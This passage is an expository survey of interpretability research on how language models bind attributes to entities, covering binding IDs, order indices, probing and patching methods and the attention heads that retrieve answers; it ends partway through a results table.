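# How Language Models Bind Attributes to Entities in Context

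## The binding problem and how it is studied inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the example prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", which the model should continue with "Ann". To do this, the model has to link pie to Ann and jam to Pete, since a record that the text mentions two people and two foods would not be enough. Researchers call this link *binding*. *Entities* are the things a text describes, such as people, boxes or shapes, and their *attributes* are what the text says about them, such as the food a person loves.

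Training cannot supply the link in advance, since the next prompt may give the jam to Ann. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) therefore conclude in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the binding must be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt, rather than in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Large models bind almost without error in short texts, but how they do it is an open question. In Feng and Steinhardt's tests, LLaMA-30b answered correctly about 99% of the time on prompts with two people and two countries.

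### Why a list of features is not enough

Suppose a network describes a scene with four numbers, which stand for green, blue, square and circle. A green square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). If the network represents both objects by adding their vectors, it gets (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a green circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), have the same sum, so the sum doesn't show which colour went with which shape. Better vectors for the four features would not help, because adding them in a different order gives the same sum.

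*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, and traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) describes one solution, which is to give every combination its own unit. But a hundred colours and a hundred shapes then need 10,000 units instead of 200, and what the network learns about green squares no longer carries over to green circles.

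The brain has the same problem. Treisman (1996), in *The Binding Problem*, lists cells tuned to combinations of features, spatial attention and synchronized firing as possible solutions. Someone who has just seen a red triangle and a blue square may report a blue triangle, a binding error known as an illusory conjunction. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* states that these errors often become more frequent when attention is elsewhere. Treisman and Kanwisher (1998), in *Perceiving visually presented objects*, add that damage to both parietal lobes produces dramatic failures of binding.

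In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the problem to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The same set also fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding a feature for each specific role, such as being the one who loves Mary, would fix this case, but the network would then need nearly as many basic features as the language has sentences. They concluded that a network could have structured symbols only by implementing a conventional symbolic machine.

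Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, replies with a construction. He divides a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them, and gives each a vector. He binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result, the tensor product, is a grid of numbers, and he represents several bindings together by adding their grids.

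A small example shows why the sum now preserves the pairing of colours with shapes. The shapes are roles, with square = (1, 1) and circle = (1, −1), and the colours are fillers, with green = (1, 2) and blue = (3, 1).

| Scene | First binding | Second binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green square, blue circle | rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) | rows (3, −3) and (1, −1) | rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) |
| Blue square, green circle | rows (3, 3) and (1, 1) | rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) | rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

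The sums now differ, and we can recover the colours from them. To find the square's colour, we take the dot product of each row of the sum with the vector for square. The first scene gives (2, 4), which is twice the vector for green, and the second gives (6, 2), which is twice the vector for blue.

This returns only the correct color because the two role vectors are at right angles. If circle were (1, 0), the same operation on the first scene would return (5, 5), which is twice green plus once blue. Smolensky calls the unwanted blue an intrusion. He proves that its size relative to the correct filler is the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the queried one, here 1/2. Corrected read-out vectors remove intrusions entirely as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With random role vectors in 1,000 dimensions and no correction, his formula predicts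 that the expected intrusions become as large as the correct answer at about 40 bindings. He describes this estimate as very conservative.

So a network can bind attributes to entities using only numbers. This doesn't establish that a trained language model does anything similar, because its designers don't build in tensor products. Any method it uses must be learned in training and carried out with the components of the transformer.

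### What a transformer can and cannot pass along

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. This running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

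Most of the computation in a layer works on one token at a time, while attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a *query* from the vector at the current token, and a *key* and a *value* from the vector at each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. If there are only two keys, with scores of 4 and 0, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the head in effect copies from the token with the higher score.

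Greff and colleagues traced the binding problem to a regular network's fixed architecture and weights, which largely determine where information goes. With attention, the route also depends on the queries and keys that a particular prompt produces. Each token also keeps its own vector, so "jam" and "pie" are not summed together at the outset. At the question, some head still has to find which of several foods goes with Ann. The query and key could match on various things. In a task about objects in boxes, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates two of them, the order of mention and the identity of the word in the question.

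In these models, the vector at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "pie" can therefore contain information about "Ann", but the vector at "Ann" is computed without "pie".

The two questions about this sentence pose different problems. For "What does Ann love?", a head can search for a token that contains information from "Ann", find "pie", and copy it. This search can't work for "Who loves pie?", because the "Ann" token never received information from "pie". The model needs an indirect route. It might use "pie" to identify the relevant clause and then retrieve the person from it, or it might find at "pie" a pointer back to "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this asymmetry central to their account.

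### The binding task

To study binding on its own, researchers use artificial prompts whose answers can be determined only from the text. In Feng and Steinhardt's definition of the task, a context contains *n* entities e₀, …, eₙ₋₁ and *n* attributes a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, drawn from a set of possible entities and a set of possible attributes, and states that each eₖ goes with aₖ. The experimenter then queries the model with one of the entities, eₖ, and the model succeeds if it ranks the answer matching aₖ above those matching the other attributes. Guessing at random among the attributes in the context succeeds with probability 1/*n*.

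In their main version, the context places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is where Bob lives. The correct answer, Bangkok, depends partly on the model's stored knowledge of capitals, but only the context connects Bob with Thailand.

They query every entity in each of 100 contexts. The model gives higher probability to attributes that appear later in the context, regardless of which entity the question is about. To correct for this, they subtract from each attribute's score the median score of the attributes at the same position in the list, then check which attribute scores highest.

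Gur-Arieh and colleagues widen the definition. A clause contains an *entity group* of two or more items, such as a person and a food, and the question may supply any item in the group and ask for any other. "Who loves pie?" and "What does Ann love?" are both possible questions about the same context. They also test contexts with up to 20 groups, while much of the earlier work stopped at two or three.

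### Probes, patches and mean interventions

A model could arrive at "Ann" in several ways, so the answer alone reveals little about how the model found it. Studies of binding commonly use three techniques to examine the model's internals, and these differ in what they can prove.

Researchers use a *probe* to test whether an activation contains a given piece of information. They write many prompts of the form "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with new names and foods each time. They record the activation at each food token in some layer and label it 1 or 2 according to its clause, then fit a simple classifier to part of the data and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeds on foods that were not in its training data, the activation carries the clause number, or something correlated with it, in an easily readable form. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*,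 Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) fit a regression of this type at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and recover their labels almost perfectly from a few dimensions. They also fit the same regression to random labels to check that the good fit is not due merely to the regression's flexibility.

A probe for order may really be detecting something that goes along with order, such as distance, because a food in the second clause is also farther from the start of the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, address this by putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts the position of every item without changing the order. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that projecting activations gives only correlative evidence. A model might encode the order of the items without using it to answer.

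*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and again on a source prompt, "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale". The researcher then replaces the activations at "pie" in the first run with those at "ale" from the second, holds the rest of the context at its original values, and asks the model what Ann loves. If the model now answers "ale", and still answers "jam" for Pete, then the activations at that one token carry both the food and whatever ties it to the second person in the prompt.

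If the answer does not change, we can't be sure that the replaced activations lack the information, because the model may also keep it elsewhere. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token right after an entity also carries its binding information, so they replace the activations at both tokens.

Another weakness of patching is that it replaces a whole vector, so it doesn't show which part of the content matters. Testing that requires prompts on which rival hypotheses predict different answers. For example, the original prompt could be "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the source prompt "Ann loves ale, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?", with the final-token vector patched from the source into the original. The model should answer "jam" if that vector carries "first clause", and "pie" if it carries the name Ann. An answer of "ale" would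 suggest that the patch came too late, in a layer where the model had already retrieved the food. The test needs at least three clauses because, with two, both hypotheses would have to share the one food that isn't the unpatched answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues build their experiments on this principle and patch just before retrieval begins. In the small model gemma-2-2b-it, the binding information gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18.

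A *mean intervention* is meant to change one property without changing the others. To change which clause a food belongs to, researchers average the activations of many foods in the second clause and subtract the average for many foods in the first. The identities of the foods roughly cancel, leaving a difference vector that reflects the change of clause. The researchers then add this vector at "jam" and subtract it at "pie". If binding information works by simple addition, the model should output that Pete loves pie and Ann loves jam. Feng and Steinhardt estimate the difference from 500 samples. They also repeat the procedure with random vectors of the same length, which barely change the answers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a version that changes the activations of the queried entity instead. The paper estimates the averages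 on half of the entities, tests them on the other half, and counts a *flip* when the model gives the attribute of the other entity.

A flip shows that the difference vector can control the answer on entities it was not fitted to. What the vector represents remains unclear, because the average retains everything that regularly differs between a first and a second clause, including distance from the start. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by editing only a small *subspace*, a few directions within the activation. In their 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues disturb activations along the directions their regression found, and accuracy drops sharply, while equal disturbances along random directions have little effect.

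Such experiments have produced four accounts of binding. Feng and Steinhardt argue that the model attaches the same abstract label, a *binding ID*, to an entity and its attribute. Dai and colleagues (2024) tie the label to the order in which items are mentioned. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that order becomes unreliable in longer lists and that models combine it with two other signals, one based on the word in the question and one that points directly at the answer. Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a grid in which each attribute has one index for its entity and another for the relation that connects them.

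## The first view: an entity and its attribute share an abstract label

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same label, called a binding ID, and uses that label to find the attribute. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", Ann and pie would both get label 0, and Pete and jam would get label 1. If the first clause were "Tim loves tea" instead, Tim and tea would get label 0.

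They describe the mechanism in four steps.

1. For the *k*-th pair in the context, the model constructs a label *k* that does not depend on which entity and attribute make up the pair.
2. At the entity's token, the model stores the entity's identity together with *k*.
3. At the attribute's token, it stores the attribute's identity together with *k*.
4. When a question names the entity, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same label.

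They add that only the identity and the label in these activations affect the answer. The model could use attention to copy Ann's name to the token "pie", but on this account the answer does not depend on such a copy. Labels would also help with the harder question "Who loves pie?", because the token "Ann" can carry label 0 before the model reads what Ann loves.

Feng and Steinhardt presented this work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Most of their experiments use LLaMA-30b. This model and the other LLaMA and Pythia models they tested date from 2023. Developers have since released many stronger models, so the numbers below come from an older generation.

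### Labels as vectors

The four steps don't specify how an activation combines an identity with a label. The simplest possibility is addition:

activation of entity *e* in pair *k* = f_E(*e*) + b_E(*k*)

activation of attribute *a* in pair *k* = f_A(*a*) + b_A(*k*)

Here f_E(*e*) and f_A(*a*) are vectors for the identities of the entity and the attribute, and b_E(*k*) and b_A(*k*) are the *binding ID vectors* for label *k*. The two binding ID vectors may differ, as long as the model treats them as matching. Addition preserves the pairing here, unlike in the coloured shapes example, because each sum combines only one item with one label.

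In a toy model of this view, each token has three numbers. The first two give the token's identity, and the third gives its label, with 1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1. To answer a question about Ann, the model multiplies her third number by each food's third number and picks the food with the larger product.

| Token | As written | Food labels exchanged | Both sides exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
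| Ann | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Pete | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| pie | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| jam | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Answer for Ann | pie | jam | pie |

In the first column, Ann's product with pie is 1 and her product with jam is −1, so the answer is pie. To exchange the food labels, we add (0, 0, −2) to pie and subtract it from jam. The foods keep their identities, but Ann's label now matches jam's. If we also exchange the people's labels, Ann's label matches pie's again, and the answer is pie again.

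In a real model, nobody knows in advance whether the label exists or which directions hold it. Feng and Steinhardt therefore derive predictions from the account and test them.

### Replacing one item at a time

If an activation contains only an identity and a label, replacing one item in a context should leave every other binding intact. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability* and test it on CAPITALS, their task about people who live in capital cities. Every name and country in the task is a single token.

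Suppose one context places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and another places Carol in the capital of Japan and David in the capital of Spain. Experimenters replace the activations at "France" with those at "Japan". On the labels account, the new activations carry the identity of Japan and label 0, so the model should answer "Tokyo" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. LLaMA-30b behaved this way. When the experimenters replaced the activations for both the first person and the first country, the model gave the new city for the new person, but spread its probability about evenly over the candidates when asked about the original person, whose activations were gone.

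Replacing only the country is the most informative of these tests. "Japan" came after "Carol" in its own context, so its activations could have contained her name. If the model answered by searching the country tokens for the name in the question, it would have found no match for Alice. It still answered correctly for the edited context, so the link must depend on something that France and Japan had in common in their two contexts. This could be a shared label or a shared position, since both countries appeared at the same place in the text.

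Because these experiments hold the rest of the context at its original values, they test only how the context stores a binding, not how the model constructs a label, which is the first of the four steps.

### Moving items without changing them

To test whether the model relies on positions, Feng and Steinhardt make use of the way LLaMA and Pythia models represent them. These models have *rotary position embeddings*. In every layer, an attention head rotates the query and the key by amounts that depend on the positions of their tokens. The score for a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* is then proportional to

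(R_m W_q x_m) · (R_n W_k x_n)

where x_m and x_n are the residual stream vectors, W_q and W_k are the learned maps that produce queries and keys, and R_m and R_n are the rotations. The model applies the rotations inside attention and does not add a position vector to the residual stream at the start. An experimenter can therefore replace R_n with the rotation for some other position. Attention then treats the token as if it stood there, although the token's own vector is unchanged.

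Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the two people in small steps, and then did the same with the two countries. If the model used position to bind people to countries, the answers should have switched completely. Swapping the people changed almost nothing, while swapping the countries gradually made the one moved to a later position a slightly more likely answer, whichever person the question was about.

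They regard this drift as a bias unrelated to binding, for two reasons. First, rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, which would favour whatever comes later in the context. Second, the median correction they apply removes the drift without using the right answers, so if the corrected model answers correctly, the information about who lives where must have come from the activations.

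This is a convincing argument against the idea that the model looks up an item's location when it answers, but the activation could still contain a record of order. The model could have written "second" into the vector at "Thailand" while reading, and changing the vector's apparent position would not alter that record. Feng and Steinhardt number their labels by the order of the pairs, so their experiments cannot distinguish an arbitrary label from an order index. Dai and colleagues argued in 2024 that the label is an order index.

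### Why the two properties imply labels

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that a model with factorizability and position independence must use their mechanism. The argument has two steps, shown here for two entity-attribute pairs.

The first step is to show that "Ann with label 0" is well defined. If we record the activations at Ann's name in any context where she is the first person, factorizability implies that they will also work as the first person's activations in every other context, regardless of the other people and the foods. They can therefore depend only on Ann's identity and on her being in the first pair. The same holds for every other person and food.

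The second step shows that the model matches items by these labels. In the activations for "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie", Ann and jam have label 0, Pete and pie have label 1, and the model answers that Ann loves jam. Exchanging the positions of the two foods puts pie next to Ann and jam next to Pete. By position independence, the model still answers that Ann loves jam. Only the labels now connect Ann to jam, so the labels must determine the answer.

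The argument requires both properties to hold exactly and in every context, but the experiments show averages over samples, and the countries did drift a little when they moved. It also requires several replacements to work as well together as each does alone. "Label" here means only whatever the activations of first-pair items have in common, so the argument does not establish that the model adds the label as a vector or explain how the retrieval step works.

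### Exchanging only the labels

Mean interventions test the additive form directly. If identity and label add up, the average difference between the activations of second and first countries is b_A(1) − b_A(0). This difference is enough to turn one label into another, even though the label vectors remain unknown.

Feng and Steinhardt swapped the countries' labels this way, then the people's, then both at once. The table shows the share of answers that agree with the original text.

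| Question about | No change | Countries' labels exchanged | People's labels exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the edit had only destroyed the labels, the model would have guessed between the two cities and been right about half the time. The last column shows that the second edit undid the first. If the edits worked by corrupting the activations, two edits should have done more damage than one. Edits with random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher in every condition.

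Edited labels also seem to carry through almost completely when the model must reason rather than just copy an answer. In a harder task, ONEHOP, the question includes facts such as that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and the model must say which colour Elizabeth likes. To answer, it must combine these facts with the binding in the context and its knowledge of capitals. Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65b, which was right 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging the labels on one side reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both sides brought it back to 71% and 77%. If the model chooses between two colours, a perfect exchange on one side would reduce accuracy to 27% and 21%.

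They also tried sentences with three items, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." They held one item constant, named a second in the question and asked for the third, which gives six arrangements. In all six, accuracy was 1.00 without changes, at most 0.03 after an exchange on one side, and at least 0.99 after an exchange on both. In their printed example, both sentences share the constant item, Italy, so the model can ignore it and match the names with the hobbies. This makes the results weaker evidence of three-way binding than they appear.

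### How far apart labels must be

A model could have a fixed stock of separate labels, or it could treat any vector in some region of activation space as a label. To find out which, Feng and Steinhardt tried to construct labels that the model had not produced. They used the smaller LLaMA-13b to save computation.

First they shifted the labels of the second person-country pair onto those of the first, so that both people and both countries had the same label. The model's accuracy fell to chance. Next they gave each pair a new label, built from contexts with three pairs. Such contexts supply two difference vectors, one from the first label to the second and one from the first to the third, and any weighted sum of the two gives a point on a plane. They fixed one pair's label at some point on this plane and moved the other pair's label over a grid.

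Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two points were close together, but the model answered correctly again when they were far apart. This worked even for points well outside the triangle formed by the three natural labels, including points with negative weights. So the model can use labels it would not have produced itself, as long as the two are distinguishable. Since random directions do not work as labels, Feng and Steinhardt conclude that labels occupy a continuous subspace with something like a measure of distance. They speculate that certain attention heads compare labels, because the dot product of a query and a key could supply such a measure.

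The grid shows only that any two labels far enough apart can work for two pairs. It doesn't show how many pairs the model could keep separate at once in the same subspace.

### Labels from other tasks and in other models

If labels are abstract, a label from a text about shapes should also work in a text about capitals. Feng and Steinhardt took CAPITALS contexts, removed the differences between the labels, and inserted differences they had estimated on another task. Each context had three pairs, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

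| Source of the inserted labels | Form of the source text | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Each person lives in the capital of a country | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | All the people come first, then all the countries, with "respectively" | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | Each person likes eating a food | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Each shape has a colour | 0.71 |
| BIOS | A short biography follows each name | 0.47 |
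| None | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

Reinserting the labels from CAPITALS itself gives an accuracy of only 0.88, so the results for labels from other tasks should be compared with that figure. Labels from PARALLEL give nearly the same accuracy, even though that task lists people and countries separately, so a label cannot simply mark items that are next to each other in a clause. Labels from SHAPES restore much of the accuracy but not all of it, which suggests that the tasks share a large part of the label and that some of it depends on the task. Labels from BIOS do worst, but the attributes in that task are whole descriptions, and the method expects one-token attributes.

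Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the transfer may occur because the model reserves a subspace for labels, whatever the task. Another possible explanation is that the model records the order of the items, which would transfer just as well because each of these texts has a first, second and third item of each kind.

To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt used contexts with three pairs and rotated the labels, so that the model should assign each person the next person's country. They counted how often the answers followed the rotation. The rotation worked in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and worked better in larger ones. They offer this as a counterexample to the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. They also speculate that large models from unrelated families converge on the same way of representing bindings, though two families are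 limited evidence for that.

### An exception in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model does not use abstract labels. The prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model must answer with the letter for the review's sentiment. The options come first so that the model must connect each letter with its text before it processes the review.

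LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so they used tulu-13b, a model further trained to follow instructions. They ran it on a second prompt with the letters swapped, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", and copied activations from the end of each option line into its run on the first prompt. Copying the activations for only the last piece of the option word ("ative" or its counterpart) and the whitespace after it was enough to make the model answer almost entirely according to the second prompt.

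Shared labels cannot explain this. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so if binding relied on shared labels, its activations would hold the same identity and the same label in both, and copying them should change nothing. The activations at the end of the option must therefore contain the letter itself, or something specific to it. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*.

It is unclear why the model binds directly here. The letter comes before the option text, so the model can copy it forward. But in CAPITALS the person also comes before the country, and there the model did not depend on a copy of the name. The exception also involves a different model, tulu-13b, whose extra training could be responsible instead of the task. LLaMA-30b failed, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

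Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied multiple-choice questions in two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their prompts put the question first, so the model can judge each option as it reads it. They trained probes to find the winning option, then reassigned the letters without changing the order of the texts. Right after the last option, the probes could still find the winning text's position but not its letter. They could find the letter only shortly before the model had to answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt conclude that the model first chooses an option by its content and then looks up the letter.

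This doesn't establish what the model looks up, but one of their patching tests gives some evidence. They changed the letter of the correct option, then restored the original vectors at the line breaks after the affected options, matching each option by its text. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the original letter regains its full score, the result was 1.02 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B. So the vector after an option seems to carry information about its letter in these models too, much as it did in tulu-13b.

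### What later work has kept

Later researchers mostly agree that models bind attributes to entities through something separate from the items' identities, but they disagree about what it is. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in models that process images, which use an object's position in the image as an index that doesn't depend on its content. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* repeats the label swap in networks trained from scratch.

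The main criticism, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is that Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs and asked only for the last item in a clause. The first point is correct and matters because a mechanism that explains nearly every answer with two pairs may explain far fewer with twenty. The second is true of CAPITALS but not of all the experiments. For the three-item sentences, Feng and Steinhardt also asked questions such as "Who from Italy likes hunting?", whose answer is the first item, and exchanging the labels worked there too.

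Researchers have also begun to explain the fourth step, retrieval, which the original account left open. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that the model keeps two copies of a reference that records order. One copy is an address stored beside the information, and the other is a pointer at the later token where the model needs that information. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head fetches the information.

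Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this kind of matching inside attention heads. Each prompt lists three boxes with their contents, followed by an instruction to swap two of them and a question about what one box contains. Oh and Demberg reused the binding ID notation and the method of average differences, but applied the differences to the queries and keys of a small group of heads. If these heads match labels, changing the labels in either the query or the keys should send attention to another pair, and the two changes should cancel out when made together.

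This is roughly what happened in Gemma-2-9B. Changing the query moved the heads' strongest attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, and changing the keys of both boxes and objects did so in 31%. Making both changes together did so in 12%, compared with 6% for random vectors. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern much more faintly. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, changing the query hardly affected attention, changing the keys affected it strongly, and the two changes did not cancel out when combined. The labels in the keys matter in this model, but the experiment does not show that the heads compare them with a label in the query. Oh and Demberg note that their method assumes labels add linearly and could miss part of the mechanism if they don't.

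## The second view: the label is a place in the order of mention

In 2024, Dai and colleagues proposed that the label an entity shares with its attribute records their order of mention. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", Pete is the second person mentioned and jam is the second food. On their account, the activations at "Pete" and "jam" therefore contain the same *order index*, which they call an ordering ID. When a question names Pete, the model retrieves the food with the same index.

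This claim is stronger than saying that the two items share a label. Arbitrary labels only have to differ from one another, but order indices form a sequence. The index for third place should lie between those for second and fourth, and adding a new pair at the start of the text should raise the index of every later pair by one.

### A direction that sorts items by order

Dai and colleagues used lists of seven objects in seven boxes, in the form "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box Z contains the", for the model to complete. They recorded the activation at the box's letter in this last sentence for 1,000 prompts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The analysis used no information about order, but in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, and clearly in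 layer 8, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters.

To find out whether the model uses this direction, they edited the activation of the first box in layer 8:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original activation, B gives its coordinates along the order directions, and Bᵀ turns coordinates back into an activation. v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit. If the direction controls the answer, one step should make the model name the second object instead of the first, two steps the third, and so on. The table shows two of the paper's examples, one with coffee as the first object in the list and one with a letter.

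| Steps added | Next object in list 1 | Model's answer | Next object in list 2 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

Dai and colleagues repeated the test with five other relations, such as objects that people sell or push, using 1,000 texts for each. Three steps made the fourth object the most common answer. They print 18 examples in all, with six edits each, which give a rough idea of the precision. In 88 of the 108 cases, the answer is the object expected from the number of steps, and in the other 20 it is off by one place. They chose these examples, so the overall rate could be lower.

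They explain the misses by proposing that each place in the order covers a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within one stretch or skips the next. This fits an order index better than arbitrary labels, since there would be no reason for arbitrary labels to line up from first to seventh.

The edit also worked in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and FLoat-7B, which is the original Llama-7B trained further on arithmetic. In FLoat-7B it raised the logit of the fifth object by up to about 10, compared with about 5 in Llama2-7B. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model more sensitive to order, which might partly explain why it is better at the task. But they set α to 5 for FLoat-7B and to 3 for Llama2-7B, so the larger effect may come partly from the larger edit.

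### Order without distance, and order without binding

Dai and colleagues put filler before the list to separate order from distance. A box's place along the direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

They also inserted interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair, enough to cover all the token positions the rest of the list had occupied. If one step along the direction meant "a few tokens farther on", the edited box would now point to an "ah". The model still switched to the second object, much as before.

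Another of their controls keeps the order but removes the binding, using sentences such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", in which no object is in any box. The positions of objects and boxes along the direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original lists. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little about the relation itself. An order index therefore can't be the model's whole record that the apple is in the box. The model could still use the index to find the apple, but something else has to represent whether the text relates the two.

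These experiments read and edit activations only in the final sentence of the prompt. They don't show how the items in the list get their indices, or which parts of the model use them.

### The attention heads that find the object

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced the route from question to answer in Llama-7B. The prompts used the same kind of list, with seven boxes. The model completed 66% of them correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among the objects.

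Their method, *path patching*, replaces only what one component passes to another. For each attention head, they took its output from a run on a prompt with random boxes and objects, fed it to a single later component, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They started from the final logits and worked backwards, then removed heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 heads in four groups. If the list contains "The apple is in Box F" and the prompt ends with "Box F contains the", the information flows as follows.

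1. Five *structure reader* heads work at "F" in the list and gather information from its clause.
2. Twenty *position detector* heads work at "F" in the final sentence. They look back to the "F" in the list and pick up the clause's place in the order.
3. Seven *position transmitter* heads work at the last token, "the", and copy this place from the nearby "F".
4. Forty *value fetcher* heads, also at the last token, use the place to direct their attention to "apple", and copy the object into the output.

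The evidence that the middle groups carry a place comes from patching between prompts. One prompt puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and asks about Box X. Another puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C. Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first. The model should then answer "computer" if the heads carry the object, or "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if they carry the object's place.

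An automatic search for heads that carry the object selected all 40 value fetchers. The same search for the place selected 14 of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters. A similar test found no group of heads that mainly carries the box's letter. The structure readers did not clearly carry the object, the place or the letter, so their name is based only on where they attend.

With these 72 heads intact and the output of every other head replaced by its average, Llama-7B still scored 66%. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero, so these particular heads are enough for the task. Removing the value fetchers left the reduced model with an accuracy of zero but the full model with 19%, so other heads in the full model must be able to do some of what the value fetchers do.

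The paper's main question was what further training changes. The same heads recovered 97% of the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a Llama-7B model trained on conversations, and 88% to 89% of the accuracy of FLoat-7B and Goat-7B, two models trained on arithmetic. Both arithmetic models were right 82% of the time. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the arithmetic models' value fetchers into the original Llama-7B on the same prompts, its accuracy rose to the same level. Arithmetic training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that Llama-7B already had.

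In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found four groups with the same roles in CodeLlama-13B. There too, the transmitter-like group sends the fetchers the object's place in the order, not its identity.

### What the model counts

"Place" could still mean several things, such as the number of clauses so far or the number of boxes. Prakash and colleagues copied the transmitter heads' output from an altered prompt and checked whether the model still answered with the object at the corresponding place in its own list. They worked out this place as if the prompt had not been altered.

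| Change to the prompt they copied from | Answers at the corresponding place |
|---|---|
| Longer wording between the object and its box | 38% |
| Filler before the list | 35% |
| Filler after the list | 34% |
| An extra object and box at the start | 25% |
| Three extra boxes named before the right clause | 20% |
| "Is not in" instead of "is in" for the right box | 18% |

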